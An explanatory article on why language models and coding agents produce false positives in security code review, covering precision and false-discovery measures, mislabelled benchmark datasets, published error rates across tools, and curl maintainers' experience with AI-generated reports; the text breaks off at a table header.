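# False positives when language models review code for security flaws: causes, groupings and remedies

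## What counts as a false positive in a security code review?

A security code review examines a program's source code for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Programmers do these reviews by hand, with rule-based tools, and now also with large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and code and answer requests in ordinary language. A model's answer consists of reports of security flaws in specific pieces of code. A false positive is a report of a flaw that the code does not have. Developers lose time re-reading the code to discover that nothing is wrong there.

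The following C function, invented for illustration, copies a person's name into a record with room for 32 bytes.

```c
struct user { char name[32]; };

void save_name(struct user *u, const char *name) {
    strcpy(u->name, name);
}
```

A model that sees only these lines might well report an out-of-bounds write. `strcpy` copies a string to its end without checking the length, so a name of more than 31 characters would run past the field and overwrite whatever lies behind it in memory. As a description of `strcpy` this is correct. But suppose that the program calls `save_name` from one place only:

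```c
void handle_request(struct user *u, const char *input) {
    if (strlen(input) > 31)
        return;
    save_name(u, input);
}
```

A name of 31 characters, plus the zero byte that ends every C string, fills the field exactly. The length check stops any longer name before the copy, so no attacker can overflow the field and the report is false. If someone deletes the check, or adds a second caller without one, the same report becomes true.

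### The terms, on the example

Security engineers would file the model's report under CWE-787, out-of-bounds write, in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of kinds of software weakness. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances. NIST, the American standards agency, has published several definitions of a vulnerability, including a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger to harmful effect. The unchecked copy in `save_name` is a weakness, but the program as a whole has no vulnerability. Many false positives are reports of weaknesses that don't make the program vulnerable.

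The source is the point where untrusted data enters the program, in this case as `input`. The sink is the place where that data could do harm, which is the `strcpy` call. The length check between them is a guard. A guard can be any check, sanitizer (code that cleans data before use) or rule of use that makes a dangerous operation safe. Data flow is the path values take through a program, here from `input` to `name` to `u->name`. Control flow is the order in which statements can execute, and it matters here because the early `return` keeps the copy from running on a long name. The interprocedural context of a function is the code outside it that determines whether it is safe. For `save_name`, that code is `handle_request`.

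A static analyser uses fixed rules to look for flaws in a program without running it. CodeQL lets users query code as a database for flows from sources to sinks, while Semgrep matches patterns in the syntax (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*). A crude rule that flags every `strcpy` would produce the same false positive as the model.

Real code depends on its callers in the same way. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) gives the example of a function in TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, that divides by a parameter called `num_splits`. The program crashes if any caller passes zero, unless every caller checks the value first. Two of the three researchers reviewed 300 functions labelled "vulnerable" in widely used research datasets and confirmed that 151 were vulnerable. They found none of these that a reader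 could judge from the function's own text. In most cases, the deciding fact was in another function that the code called or in an argument that a caller passed in.

Static analysis researchers call code like `save_name` a latent bug, meaning one that does harm only under some calling conditions. A careful reviewer may still want to know about it, since the next programmer to call the function may forget the check. The model's remark would be sound as advice on making the code sturdier, but it is a false positive when the model presents it as a flaw in the current program.

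### Reviewing a snippet and reviewing a project

In the simplest kind of review, a person pastes a function into a chat and asks whether it is secure. The model has only the pasted text, the wording of the question and what it learned in training. It cannot open `handle_request`, so it has to assume something about the length of `name`, and its verdict depends on that assumption.

In some experiments the model did not even receive the whole function. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues) found that about 49% of vulnerable functions exceed 512 tokens (the word fragments that models process), a common input limit among the models in the research it surveyed. Current chat models accept far more, so the missing caller is the larger problem for them.

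An agent is a model that can open files, search a project and run tools over many steps. Li and colleagues studied the session logs of two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents typically read the source file first, then ran text-search commands such as `grep` to find functions of interest. One search for `save_name` would find its caller and the length check. But in one file of more than 17,000 lines, neither agent identified the project's own memory-allocation function, so both missed a memory leak that involved it.

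Commercial products are designed to include a checking stage, according to their vendors. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes an agent that starts from a threat model, an editable description of what the system trusts and where it is most exposed. The documentation in OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes the agent going through a project one commit (a recorded set of changes) at a time and testing likely flaws in an isolated environment before showing them to anyone. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a model that follows variables across files, then re-examines each finding to prove or disprove it.

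*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer, reproduces parts of a security review of curl by Anthropic's Mythos model. Curl is a file-transfer program with over twenty billion installations, and the review covered about 178,000 lines of its code. Subagents read files in parallel, and the main session rechecked every candidate flaw against the source before recording it. The review used no static analyser.

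### Precision, recall and the two false rates

A detector's verdict on a piece of code has four possible outcomes. Reporting a vulnerable function is a true positive (TP), and failing to report one is a false negative (FN). Reporting a safe function is a false positive (FP), and not reporting one is a true negative (TN). Four measures are calculated from the counts of these outcomes.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
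|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of reports that are true |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of real flaws that the detector reports |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of safe code samples that it reports as flawed |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) = 1 − precision | share of reports that are false |

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because they have similar names and the same numerator, but their values can differ widely. In a project of 10,000 functions, of which 1% are vulnerable, a detector with a recall of 80% finds 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions. If its false positive rate is 15%, it also reports 1,485 of the 9,900 safe functions. Only 80 of its 1,565 reports are then true, so its precision is 5.1% and its false discovery rate is 94.9%. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, it would make 99 false reports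 alongside the 80 true ones, for a precision of 44.7%.

The general relation, with *v* for the share of functions that are vulnerable, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, is

precision = *r·v* / (*r·v* + *f·*(1 − *v*))

With *v* at 1% and *r* at 80%, a developer gets more true reports than false ones only if *f* stays below about 0.8%. The 15% in the example is the lower end of the range that Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) measured for general-purpose models in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, though they develop a competing security model.

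The base rate, which is the share of code that is vulnerable, affects the result of this formula most. The same detector with the 15% rate would have a precision of 84%, rather than 5%, on a test set where half the functions are vulnerable. Balanced test sets are common in this field, and a collection of patched pairs (a vulnerable function together with its repaired version) is always balanced, so precision measured on such a set does not apply to a working project.

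The 1% is an assumption, and the true share varies by project. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) merged and corrected three large datasets and found that 2.96% of the functions were vulnerable. Their data comes from projects and commits with known security fixes, so the share in ordinary code may well be lower.

Other common scores also mislead when flaws are rare. A program that calls every function safe would reach 97% accuracy on Zhang and Chen's collection while finding no flaws. Many papers instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) object in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that F1 combines missed flaws and false alarms into one penalty, even though nearly all real code is safe and the large number of false alarms is the practical obstacle. They propose capping the false positive rate at a low level, such as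 0.5%, and measuring how many flaws the detector misses.

The false positive rate is hard to compute for agents that review whole projects, because it requires a count of safe samples and a project has no natural unit to count. Recall can't be computed either unless the total number of flaws in the project is known. Researchers can instead take a sample of the reports, judge each one, and divide the number of false reports by the sample size. Li and colleagues do this and call the result the sampled false discovery rate.

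### Four different things that people call false

The curl review shows how much the number of false positives depends on the definition. The Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and deemed another "just a bug". The other three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already explains to programmers who use the library, and the maintainer called these false positives.

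The false discovery rate is 80% if only a vulnerability counts as a true report, and 60% if the plain bug is not counted as false, which is how the maintainer counted it. The rate may even be zero if a report is false only when the code does not behave as the model described, because nothing in his account suggests that the model invented any of the behaviour. Five reports are too few to support a rate, but the three figures differ only because the definitions do. The same review also described about twenty bugs without calling them vulnerabilities, and the maintainer found barely any false positives among them.

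The clearest false positive is a report of a flaw that does not exist, like the overflow in `save_name`. The harmful event cannot happen, either because a guard prevents it or because the code does not work as the model described.

A defect without a security effect is a real bug that a developer may want to fix, but an attacker gains nothing from it. For example, a command-line tool that crashes when its own user gives it a malformed settings file usually has this kind of defect. The same crash in a server that reads files from strangers could be a vulnerability, so the verdict depends on who controls the input.

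In false positives about documented or intended behaviour, the model correctly describes what the code does but is wrong about what the code is supposed to do. If the documentation of `save_name` told callers to pass at most 31 characters, that rule would be a guard, and a caller who broke it would be responsible for the overflow. Reasonable people disagree about how much documentation can excuse, and in practice the project's maintainers decide.

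All of these are false positives in the strict sense, because the code does not have the security flaw that the model reported. But they need different remedies. Reading the program more accurately would stop the model from reporting the nonexistent overflow, but to avoid reporting intended behaviour, it needs to know the project's purpose and likely attackers. Dahiya and colleagues therefore keep separate categories for findings with no impact, intended behaviour, theoretical attacks and several other kinds of useless report, and they reserve "false positive" for findings with no security relevance at all. For the same set of reports, their narrow definition will give a lower false positive rate than the strict one.

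A correct verdict with the wrong cause is harder to classify. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in which a call to `strncpy` reads beyond the end of a buffer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified the function as vulnerable, but it blamed a different call, `sprintf`, and praised the faulty `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who followed that explanation would repair the wrong line and leave the flaw in place. An experiment that scores only yes or no would record a true positive. Lu and colleagues score it as a missed flaw, and they found wrong reasoning behind 30.3% of correct verdicts. If a report is a claim about a particular flaw, the answer contains both a false positive about `sprintf` and a false negative about `strncpy`.

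### When the reference label is wrong

Researchers score a detector by comparing its reports with reference labels, which contain errors of their own. Most large datasets take these labels from repair commits, the changes with which a project fixed a known vulnerability. According to Ding and colleagues, dataset builders usually collect repair commits from public databases and label the old version of every function a commit changed as vulnerable. They label the new version, and every function the commit left unchanged, as safe. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) points out that this method made large training sets possible by replacing expert judgement with data engineering.

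Labelling every function changed in a repair commit as vulnerable is unreliable because the commit often changes more than the faulty function. Zhang and Chen trace one case in zstd, a compression library. A single commit changed four functions, and BigVul, one of the most widely used datasets, labels all four vulnerable. One change affects what the program does, and the other three only add debugging messages. Zhang and Chen triggered a one-byte overflow in the first function and found no fault in the others. Under BigVul's labels, a detector that reports only the faulty function has a recall of 25%, while one that reports all four is credited with four true positives, including the three functions where Zhang and Chen found no fault.

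Risse and colleagues sorted the wrong "vulnerable" labels in their sample by origin. Between 38% and 66% of them, depending on the dataset, came from changes required by a repair elsewhere in the code. For example, if a repair adds a buffer-size parameter to one function, every caller has to change too. Another 8% to 31% came from unrelated edits such as comments and spacing. The rest came from commits that did not repair a vulnerability. This was most common in the Devign dataset (54% of its wrong labels), whose builders had selected commits by security-related keywords in the commit messages.

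Several groups have checked how many "vulnerable" labels are right.

| Dataset | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Zhang and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 39% | 40% |
| Devign | 24% | 47% | – |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| PrimeVul | 86–92% | – | 92% |

Ding and colleagues took the BigVul and DiverseVul figures from an earlier audit and built PrimeVul themselves, with stricter labelling rules. The hand checks covered 50 or 100 functions per dataset. Zhang and Chen had an agent check all 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in three datasets by rebuilding the historical programs and trying to trigger the flaws. It confirmed 57.2%, rejected 19.0% and left 22.3% undecided; the remaining 1.5% yielded no usable test. Their percentages in the table are therefore conservative, especially for DiverseVul, where about a third of the labels stayed undecided. An older audit, *Data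 Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), put the share of inaccurate labels at 20% to 71% in the real-world datasets it covered.

The columns differ partly because the studies define a vulnerable function differently. Ding and colleagues exclude a function if the flaw is spread over several functions. Risse and colleagues count only the function at fault, while the 2023 audit also accepted functions that call it. Even with shared rules, the two researchers who labelled the functions for Risse and colleagues agreed at first on only 82% of them. At least for single functions, there is no undisputed set of correct labels.

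When safe code is wrongly labelled "vulnerable", a detector that flags it gets credit for a correct finding, which hides a false positive and raises the detector's score. Zhang and Chen rescored the existing BigVul predictions of LineVul, a small detector trained on code, using corrected labels. Its precision fell from 91% to 47%. They had also dropped undecided functions from the test set, so the corrected labels may not account for the whole fall, but much of the earlier precision clearly came from matching wrong labels.

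A wrong "safe" label turns a true report into a false positive. Such errors arise because code is usually labelled safe when no one has recorded a flaw in it. *Beyond the Diff* (2026), which presents a newer dataset of 503,332 functions, acknowledges that a commit may only partly fix a flaw and that untouched functions may contain unknown vulnerabilities. In their test on known flaws, Li and colleagues count a warning in a vulnerable file as false if it does not match the known flaw, though they accept that a few of these warnings may be genuine discoveries. There is some evidence that detectors flag mislabelled code more often than chance would predict. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026), where models had to recognise security repairs among commits, 7.6% of randomly drawn commits labelled harmless had the wrong label, and the share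 was higher among the models' supposed false positives.

The clearest examples come from Phoenix, a detector that checks code against a written specification of secure behaviour. In *Security Is Relative*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested it on patched pairs from PrimeVul and examined the 97 repaired functions that, according to the labels, it had wrongly reported. They found a genuine security concern in 17 of them. One function, from the machine emulator QEMU, contains a developer's note that the code still needs to detect a buffer that is too short, and Phoenix had reported that missing check. In the media toolkit Gpac, the repair enlarged one buffer and then copied its contents into another without checking that they fit. A repair in TensorFlow Lite changed a size to an unsigned number type but kept a check for values of zero or less, which no longer catches the overflow because an unsigned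 number cannot be negative.

Wang and Huang also found practically identical code with opposite labels. A function in mruby, a small implementation of Ruby, appears once as safe, because a commit had fixed one vulnerability in it, and once as vulnerable, because it still contained another. Both labels are defensible if "safe" means safe from one particular flaw, but a detector that answers only yes or no must get one of them wrong.

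Counting the 17 cases as true reports raises Phoenix's precision from 79% to about 83%, but the other 80 are still false positives. Wang and Huang were also judging their own detector, and a "genuine concern" is a looser category than a flaw that somebody has triggered.

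## How often are models' vulnerability reports false?

Published false discovery rates for language models range from under 10% to nearly 100%. Better models account for only part of that spread. In one comparison, two tools both used GPT-5.4, but 9% of one tool's reports on C and C++ code were false, compared with 95% of the other's. The rate also depends on how much code the model is given, how many of its reports someone discards before counting, and who judges the rest.

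### Reviews of whole projects

Li and colleagues compared five specialised model-based detectors, two general coding agents and four static analysers on 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, including several parts of the Linux kernel, the editor Vim and the build server Jenkins. The tools looked for eight kinds of flaw, such as memory leaks and path traversal (tricking a program into opening files outside the folder it should use).

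On these projects the team measured only the sampled false discovery rate. Some tools produced thousands of reports, so the team kept at most 300 per tool and project, 6,442 in all. They gave Codex access to the repository and had it label each report as true or false. They checked 621 of these labels by hand and found 94.36% correct.

| Tool | Reports judged | False, C/C++ | False, Java |
|---|---|---|---|
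| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 44 | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 131 | 74% | 82% |
| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | 414 | 95% | – |
| KNighter (GPT-5.4) | 270 | 96% | – |
| IRIS (GPT-4) | 1,912 | – | 97.80% |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | 268 | – | 79% |
| INFERROI (GPT-5.4) | 352 | – | 96% |
| LLMDFA (GPT-5.4) | 10 | – | 100% |
| CodeQL | 829 | 86% | 77% |
| Semgrep | 369 | 100% | 93% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 345 | 86% | – |
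| SpotBugs | 631 | – | 86% |

Across the whole sample, 92% of reports (5,896) were false. That average mostly reflects the noisiest tools, since IRIS with GPT-4 alone contributed 30% of the reports. The static analysers did about as badly as most of the specialised detectors.

The two agents, Codex and Claude Code, made far fewer reports than most of the other tools. Codex was wrong in 9 of its 44 reports (20%) and Claude Code in 103 of its 131 (79%). Codex therefore made more true reports than Claude Code, 35 against 28, with a third as many reports in total. Claude Code did better on a separate set of 265 known vulnerabilities, where it found 192 and Codex found 165.

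One objection to these figures is that Codex judged its own reports as well as the other tools'. If it misreads some code while looking for flaws, it may misread the same code again as a judge and label its false report true. The hand check removes much of this concern. Li and colleagues sampled up to five reports that Codex had labelled true and up to five that it had labelled false for each tool in each project. Codex never had more than five of either kind in one project, so people presumably checked all 44 of its reports. Still, the 94.36% is an average over all the tools, and the labels on those 44 could be less accurate. If three of the "true" labels were wrong, Codex's share of false reports would rise from 20% to 27%, still far below Claude Code's.

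Li and colleagues attribute the gap between the agents to effort. Codex made 32.16 tool calls (file reads, searches and other commands) per report, and Claude Code made 20.63. But Codex made fewer calls in total, 1,415 against 2,702, and its ratio is higher because it made so few reports. Codex may have investigated each suspicion more thoroughly, or it may just have required stronger evidence before reporting one. The two agents also ran on different models, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

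With a newer model, the detector IRIS made a smaller share of false reports but also found fewer real flaws. IRIS has a model label a project's functions as possible sources or sinks, uses CodeQL to search for flows between them, and then has the model re-examine the results. On 12 Java projects, it made 2,789 reports with GPT-4, of which 97.80% were false, and 268 with GPT-5.4, of which 78.73% were false. Of 105 known Java vulnerabilities, it found 43 with GPT-4 and 33 with GPT-5.4. The other four specialised detectors gained almost nothing from the same upgrade, and KNighter's false share rose from 81% to 96%.

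The share of false reports also varies between projects. Four of Claude Code's 15 reports on the media toolkit Gpac were false, while all nine of its reports on the Linux network drivers were. Any detector looks more precise on a project with many undiscovered flaws, just as it does on a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe samples.

### Two tests by a company that sells an analyser

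The company behind Semgrep had done a similar test a year earlier with weaker models and human judges. For *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), its researchers ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Codex with o4-mini, on 11 large Python web applications. They triaged all 445 findings by hand and tested many on the running application. Claude Code was right in 46 of 330 reports and Codex in 21 of 115, so 86% and 82% of the reports were false. These are false discovery rates, though the company calls them false positive rates.

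Accuracy varied by kind of flaw. Claude Code did best on insecure direct object references, where a user can open someone else's record by changing an identifier in the request, with 13 of 59 reports correct. It was right in only 2 of 38 reports of SQL injection, where an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. Codex was wrong in all 28 of its reports of cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, but right in 8 of 17 reports of path traversal.

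Claude Code's best figure, for insecure direct object references, depends on one application, where all ten of its reports of that flaw were true. In the other ten applications combined, 3 of its 49 such reports were true.

Two features of the test probably raised the false share. Semgrep told the agent in the prompt that someone had already reported "several" vulnerabilities of the given kind in the code, which suggested there were some to find. Semgrep also counted harmless hardening advice as false, such as a suggestion to rewrite a database query that was already safe. This strict definition is reasonable, though the researchers considered such reports less serious than other false positives.

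The company's newer results look much better. In Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had a precision of 71.4% and GPT-5.5 had 68.8%, so roughly three reports in ten were false. Anthropic's Claude Security, running on Opus 4.8, had a precision of 63.6%. The drop in the share of false reports from 86% to about 30% can't be attributed purely to better models, because the company used a different collection of code and had tuned the new prompt, which describes common patterns, things to skip and a way to investigate.

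The models also missed most of the vulnerabilities that the company's researchers had established in the code. Opus 4.8 found 12.6% of them, and GPT-5.5 found 9.2%. Semgrep's own product, which uses static analysis to choose the places that Opus 4.8 examines, found 43.5% at a precision of 69.4%. Semgrep has an interest in that result, but the numbers are consistent with its explanation that the models judged individual places fairly well but never examined most of them.

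### Verdicts on single functions

In experiments on single functions, by contrast, the model must give a verdict on every function, including the safe ones, so researchers can compute an actual false positive rate. Dahiya and colleagues gave six general-purpose models 150 functions in C, Java and Python and asked whether each was vulnerable and, if so, to which CWE. Their counts imply that 78 functions were vulnerable and 72 were safe.

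| Model | Recall | False positive rate | False discovery rate | Share of all functions reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 28% | 22% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 33% | 29% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 36% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 46% | 32% | 69% |

Four of the six models reported 60% to 69% of the functions as vulnerable, although only 52% were. The share they reported may be somewhat higher, because these figures leave out reports that named the wrong CWE for a vulnerable function, which the scoring doesn't credit. Over-reporting was worst in C, where, according to Dahiya and colleagues, four of the models found at least 95% of the flaws but had a precision of at most 58%.

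The false discovery rates in the table are lower than those from whole projects because the test set is balanced. If 1% of functions were vulnerable, as in the earlier example, 98 of every 100 reports by Sonnet 4.6 would be false.

Agents on real projects do better than this projection because they don't give a verdict on every function. In the test by Li and colleagues, Codex made 44 reports on about 25 million lines of code. It would have made far more if it had reported a third of all safe functions, as GPT-5.4 did in the function test. Codex was also running GPT-5.4, but it could look up callers and drop a suspicion without reporting it. In the function test, the model ran without its reasoning mode and saw one function at a time. That test therefore measures how a model responds when forced to choose with little context, and its rates don't apply to agents.

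Dahiya and colleagues argue from these results that security needs specialised models, and they have built one. Their model wrongly reported 7 of the 72 safe functions, compared with 11 for Codex 5.3. A difference of four functions is too small to show that specialisation helps. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash wrongly reported 31 and 33 of the 72, far too many to be explained by chance in the sample.

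### Asking the same question a hundred times

A model's answer also varies between runs. Semgrep's researchers gave Claude Code the same prompt on the same application three times and got 3, 6 and then 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. A false discovery rate from a single run therefore depends partly on chance, especially when the run produced few reports.

Sean Heelan, a vulnerability researcher, measured this variation by giving OpenAI's o3 model the same request 100 times (*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, 2025). The request included about 3,300 lines from ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The code contained a use-after-free that he had found himself, a flaw that lets a program go on using memory after releasing it. He asked o3 to look for this kind of flaw and to report nothing when in doubt.

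The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no flaw in 66. Heelan counts another 28 reports as false positives. He does not explain why the three numbers add up to 102; perhaps a few runs produced more than one report.

In these results, o3 raised 28 false alarms in 100 runs, so most runs raised none. But it made only 36 reports in total, so its false discovery rate, the share of reports that were false, was 78%. The first figure measures how often a single request will waste a developer's time, and the second measures how likely a report is to be false. Neither is a false positive rate, because that is measured on safe code and the code was vulnerable in every run.

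Repeating the request makes the model more likely to find the flaw but doesn't make its reports more reliable. If the runs are independent, ten of them have a 57% chance of finding the flaw at least once. They also produce 2.8 false alarms on average, which the reader still has to tell apart from any correct reports.

o3 did worse with more code. When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines in one request, it found the original flaw in only 1 run of 100. In the same batch, he came across a report of a similar, previously unknown flaw, the one whose CVE number (an identifier for a publicly recorded vulnerability) appears in his title. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, or roughly 98% noise. He still considered the search worthwhile because the new flaw was real, remotely reachable and in the Linux kernel, but someone with less time, or less ability to recognise the one good report,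 might not.

The experiment is old for this field. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the original flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Sonnet 3.5 never found it, so performance was already changing quickly between models. The distinction between the number of false alarms per run and the share of reports that are false also applies to newer models.

### The figures that Anthropic publishes

Anthropic has published much lower rates for its strongest models. In May 2026, it reported first results from using Mythos Preview to search open-source projects for vulnerabilities. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had assessed 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid. But they confirmed only 62.4% of the assessed findings as high or critical.

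By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard listed 37,966 candidates from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, a "true positive rate" of 94.2%. This gives a false discovery rate of 5.8%, lower than in any of the tests above.

This rate applies only to the reviewed findings, which are about one in six candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis from the program, before triage. The reviewed candidates are not a random sample, because the process prioritizes those of critical and high severity. The other 31,590 candidates could contain a similar share of false reports or a much larger one.

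Anthropic also defines true positives generously. It includes findings that someone had already reported, which is fair when the question is whether the flaw exists. It also includes "won't fix" findings, where the bug is real but the maintainers are unlikely to act on it, for example because it falls outside the project's threat model or affects code that is not normally reached. Under the strict definition used here, many of those would be false positives. Anthropic calls the number only one proxy for impact and says that a reviewing firm may sometimes be mistaken.

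The security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the reported vulnerabilities had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer five months into Project Glasswing.

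Neither observation is evidence that the reports were false. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them, but a real flaw can go unpatched for months, and Anthropic says human review is the step that delays disclosure. The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer because, although there are good reasons to hide an unpatched flaw, outsiders can't check the 94.2% figure until the details are published.

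### The same reports, judged by a maintainer

A partial check became possible in the autumn, when Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects that ask for it. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), enrolled projects get the reports directly, without the human review that usually comes first for other projects. Their maintainers therefore see reports much closer to the system's own output.

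Curl enrolled at the end of October. On 5 November it received an automated email that reported 45 security vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity, along with 23 ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes that his team accepted 5 of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They considered 36 "just bugs" and 3 not bugs at all. The fix suggested in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about.

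Under the strict definition, 40 of the 45 reports (89%) were false. If a report counts as true whenever it describes a real bug, only 4 (9%) were false. Anthropic's dashboard uses a definition close to the second one, and its share of valid reports, 94.2%, is close to curl's 91%. Curl's experience is therefore consistent with the published rate, but it suggests that even an accurate rate of this kind is of little use to a maintainer estimating how many vulnerabilities to expect.

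Curl is a hard test because years of audits and automated testing have left few serious flaws to find. The project has also gradually become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, because so many recent reports depended on combinations of options nobody is likely to use. Some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Even so, plain bugs made up about 43% of all vulnerability reports to curl earlier in 2026, compared with 80% in this batch. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call their findings vulnerabilities.

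Earlier scans of curl with other AI tools also found far more real bugs than real vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* says these scans, mainly with AISLE, ZeroPath and Codex Security, led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the findings were confirmed vulnerabilities. The post doesn't give the number of false reports, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

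### What reaches maintainers

The share of invalid submissions a project receives is a poor measure of how often any model is wrong, because most reports pass through a person who may filter them first. If a model produces ten findings and only one is real, a careful researcher may test them and submit only that one, while someone hoping for a quick reward may submit all ten. The maintainer receives no false reports from the first person and nine from the second, although the model made the same errors. Submissions also come from many models with different prompts, and the maintainer seldom knows which were used.

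At the beginning of 2026, Stenberg was still complaining about the worthless AI reports that curl received, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. By late autumn he wrote that invented and hallucinated reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Models had improved in the meantime, and they often supplied an input that triggered the problem, which makes baseless reports easier to avoid. But the senders may also have changed their habits, and his account doesn't separate the two effects.

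The work did not decrease after the nonsense reports disappeared. Curl received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all written with some help from AI. By November 2026 it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 188 published in its whole history up to May. A report of a real but trivial bug takes longer to dismiss than a report of an invented one, because someone has to understand the bug and then decide whether an attacker could use it. The reports are also often repetitive and hundreds of lines long.

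On 26 October curl changed its rules so that reports of low or medium severity go straight to its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess them. Only high and critical reports stay private until a fix is ready. Stenberg attributes the change entirely to the volume of reports and says the main maintainers are overloaded. He accepts that attackers will get slightly more time to exploit minor flaws. The team had also considered rejecting all low-severity reports, but the CVE system has an appeals process, through which someone else would assign a number to any real vulnerability that curl refused to record.

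## How can false reports be grouped by cause?

The figures so far count false reports but don't show what caused them, and the remedy depends on the cause. Showing a model more of the project helps if it never opened the file with the length check for `save_name`, but not if it read the check and then left it out of its argument.

Most of the causes that researchers have described fit under six plain names. In the `save_name` example, they would look like this:

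- Context not seen: the model never reads `handle_request`, so it doesn't know that the check exists.
- Path misread: it reads `handle_request` but thinks that the program still reaches the copy after the early `return`.
- Guard missed: it has the check in view and ignores it.
- Operation misclassified: it takes a harmless operation for a dangerous one, for example a project's own length-limited copy function for a plain `strcpy`.
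- Definition or threat misjudged: it describes the code correctly, but the behaviour is not the kind of flaw in question, or only an implausible attacker could use it.
- Facts invented: it describes a second, unchecked caller that does not exist.

*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes invented vulnerabilities, wrong patches and old flaws repackaged as new reports. This grouping is not based on cause, and it is more useful for handling incoming reports than for improving a detector.

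### How researchers made three of the groupings

In their 24-project comparison, Li and colleagues sorted false positives into eight causes in four groups. Two of them read up to ten reports per tool and project, 355 in all, which took more than 150 hours. They derived the categories from the cases instead of starting with a fixed list. Each then labelled the false positives independently, and they settled their disagreements afterwards.

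Codex then used the eight causes to label all 5,896 false positives in the larger sample. For each, it had the repository, the tool's report, a description of how the tool works and the definitions of the causes. It could propose a new cause, but the team reviewed its labels and saw no need for one.

Lu and colleagues studied the explanations models give for their verdicts. They took 114 known vulnerabilities, each with its repaired version, and gave the 228 samples to ten models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Grok 4. Each model saw every sample twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that named the CWE. Each of the 4,560 answers contained a verdict and a root cause, and GPT-5 judged whether the cause matched a reference diagnosis that people had checked.

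People then read 400 answers, half of which GPT-5 had judged right and half wrong. They derived twelve categories of reasoning failure from the roughly 200 flawed explanations. GPT-5 applied these categories to all 2,846 answers with a mismatched root cause, and it could assign several to one answer.

The third grouping comes almost entirely from models. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied five small open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them (training them further on examples of the task). Whenever one of them gave a wrong verdict, Qwen3.5-plus compared that model's explanation with a reference explanation and summarised what had gone wrong. Qwen3.5-plus then condensed 3,000 of the summaries into eight categories and assigned every failure to one of them.

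Huang and colleagues do not report that anyone checked these categories or labels by hand. They warn that the results reflect the evaluating model's descriptions of the failures, which may not match what happened inside the fine-tuned models.

The reference explanations are another weak point. GPT-5.4 wrote them after being told whether each function was labelled vulnerable or safe. The labels came from three merged datasets, including DiverseVul, which has many wrong "vulnerable" labels. If a label was wrong, GPT-5.4 had to justify a wrong answer, and Qwen3.5-plus would then count the fine-tuned model's disagreement with that answer as an error.

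### The causes side by side

The table shows approximate matches between the original categories, slightly shortened, and the six plain names. "Flawed premise" appears twice because it covers wrong assumptions both about what a function does and about whom the program trusts.

| Plain name | Li and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
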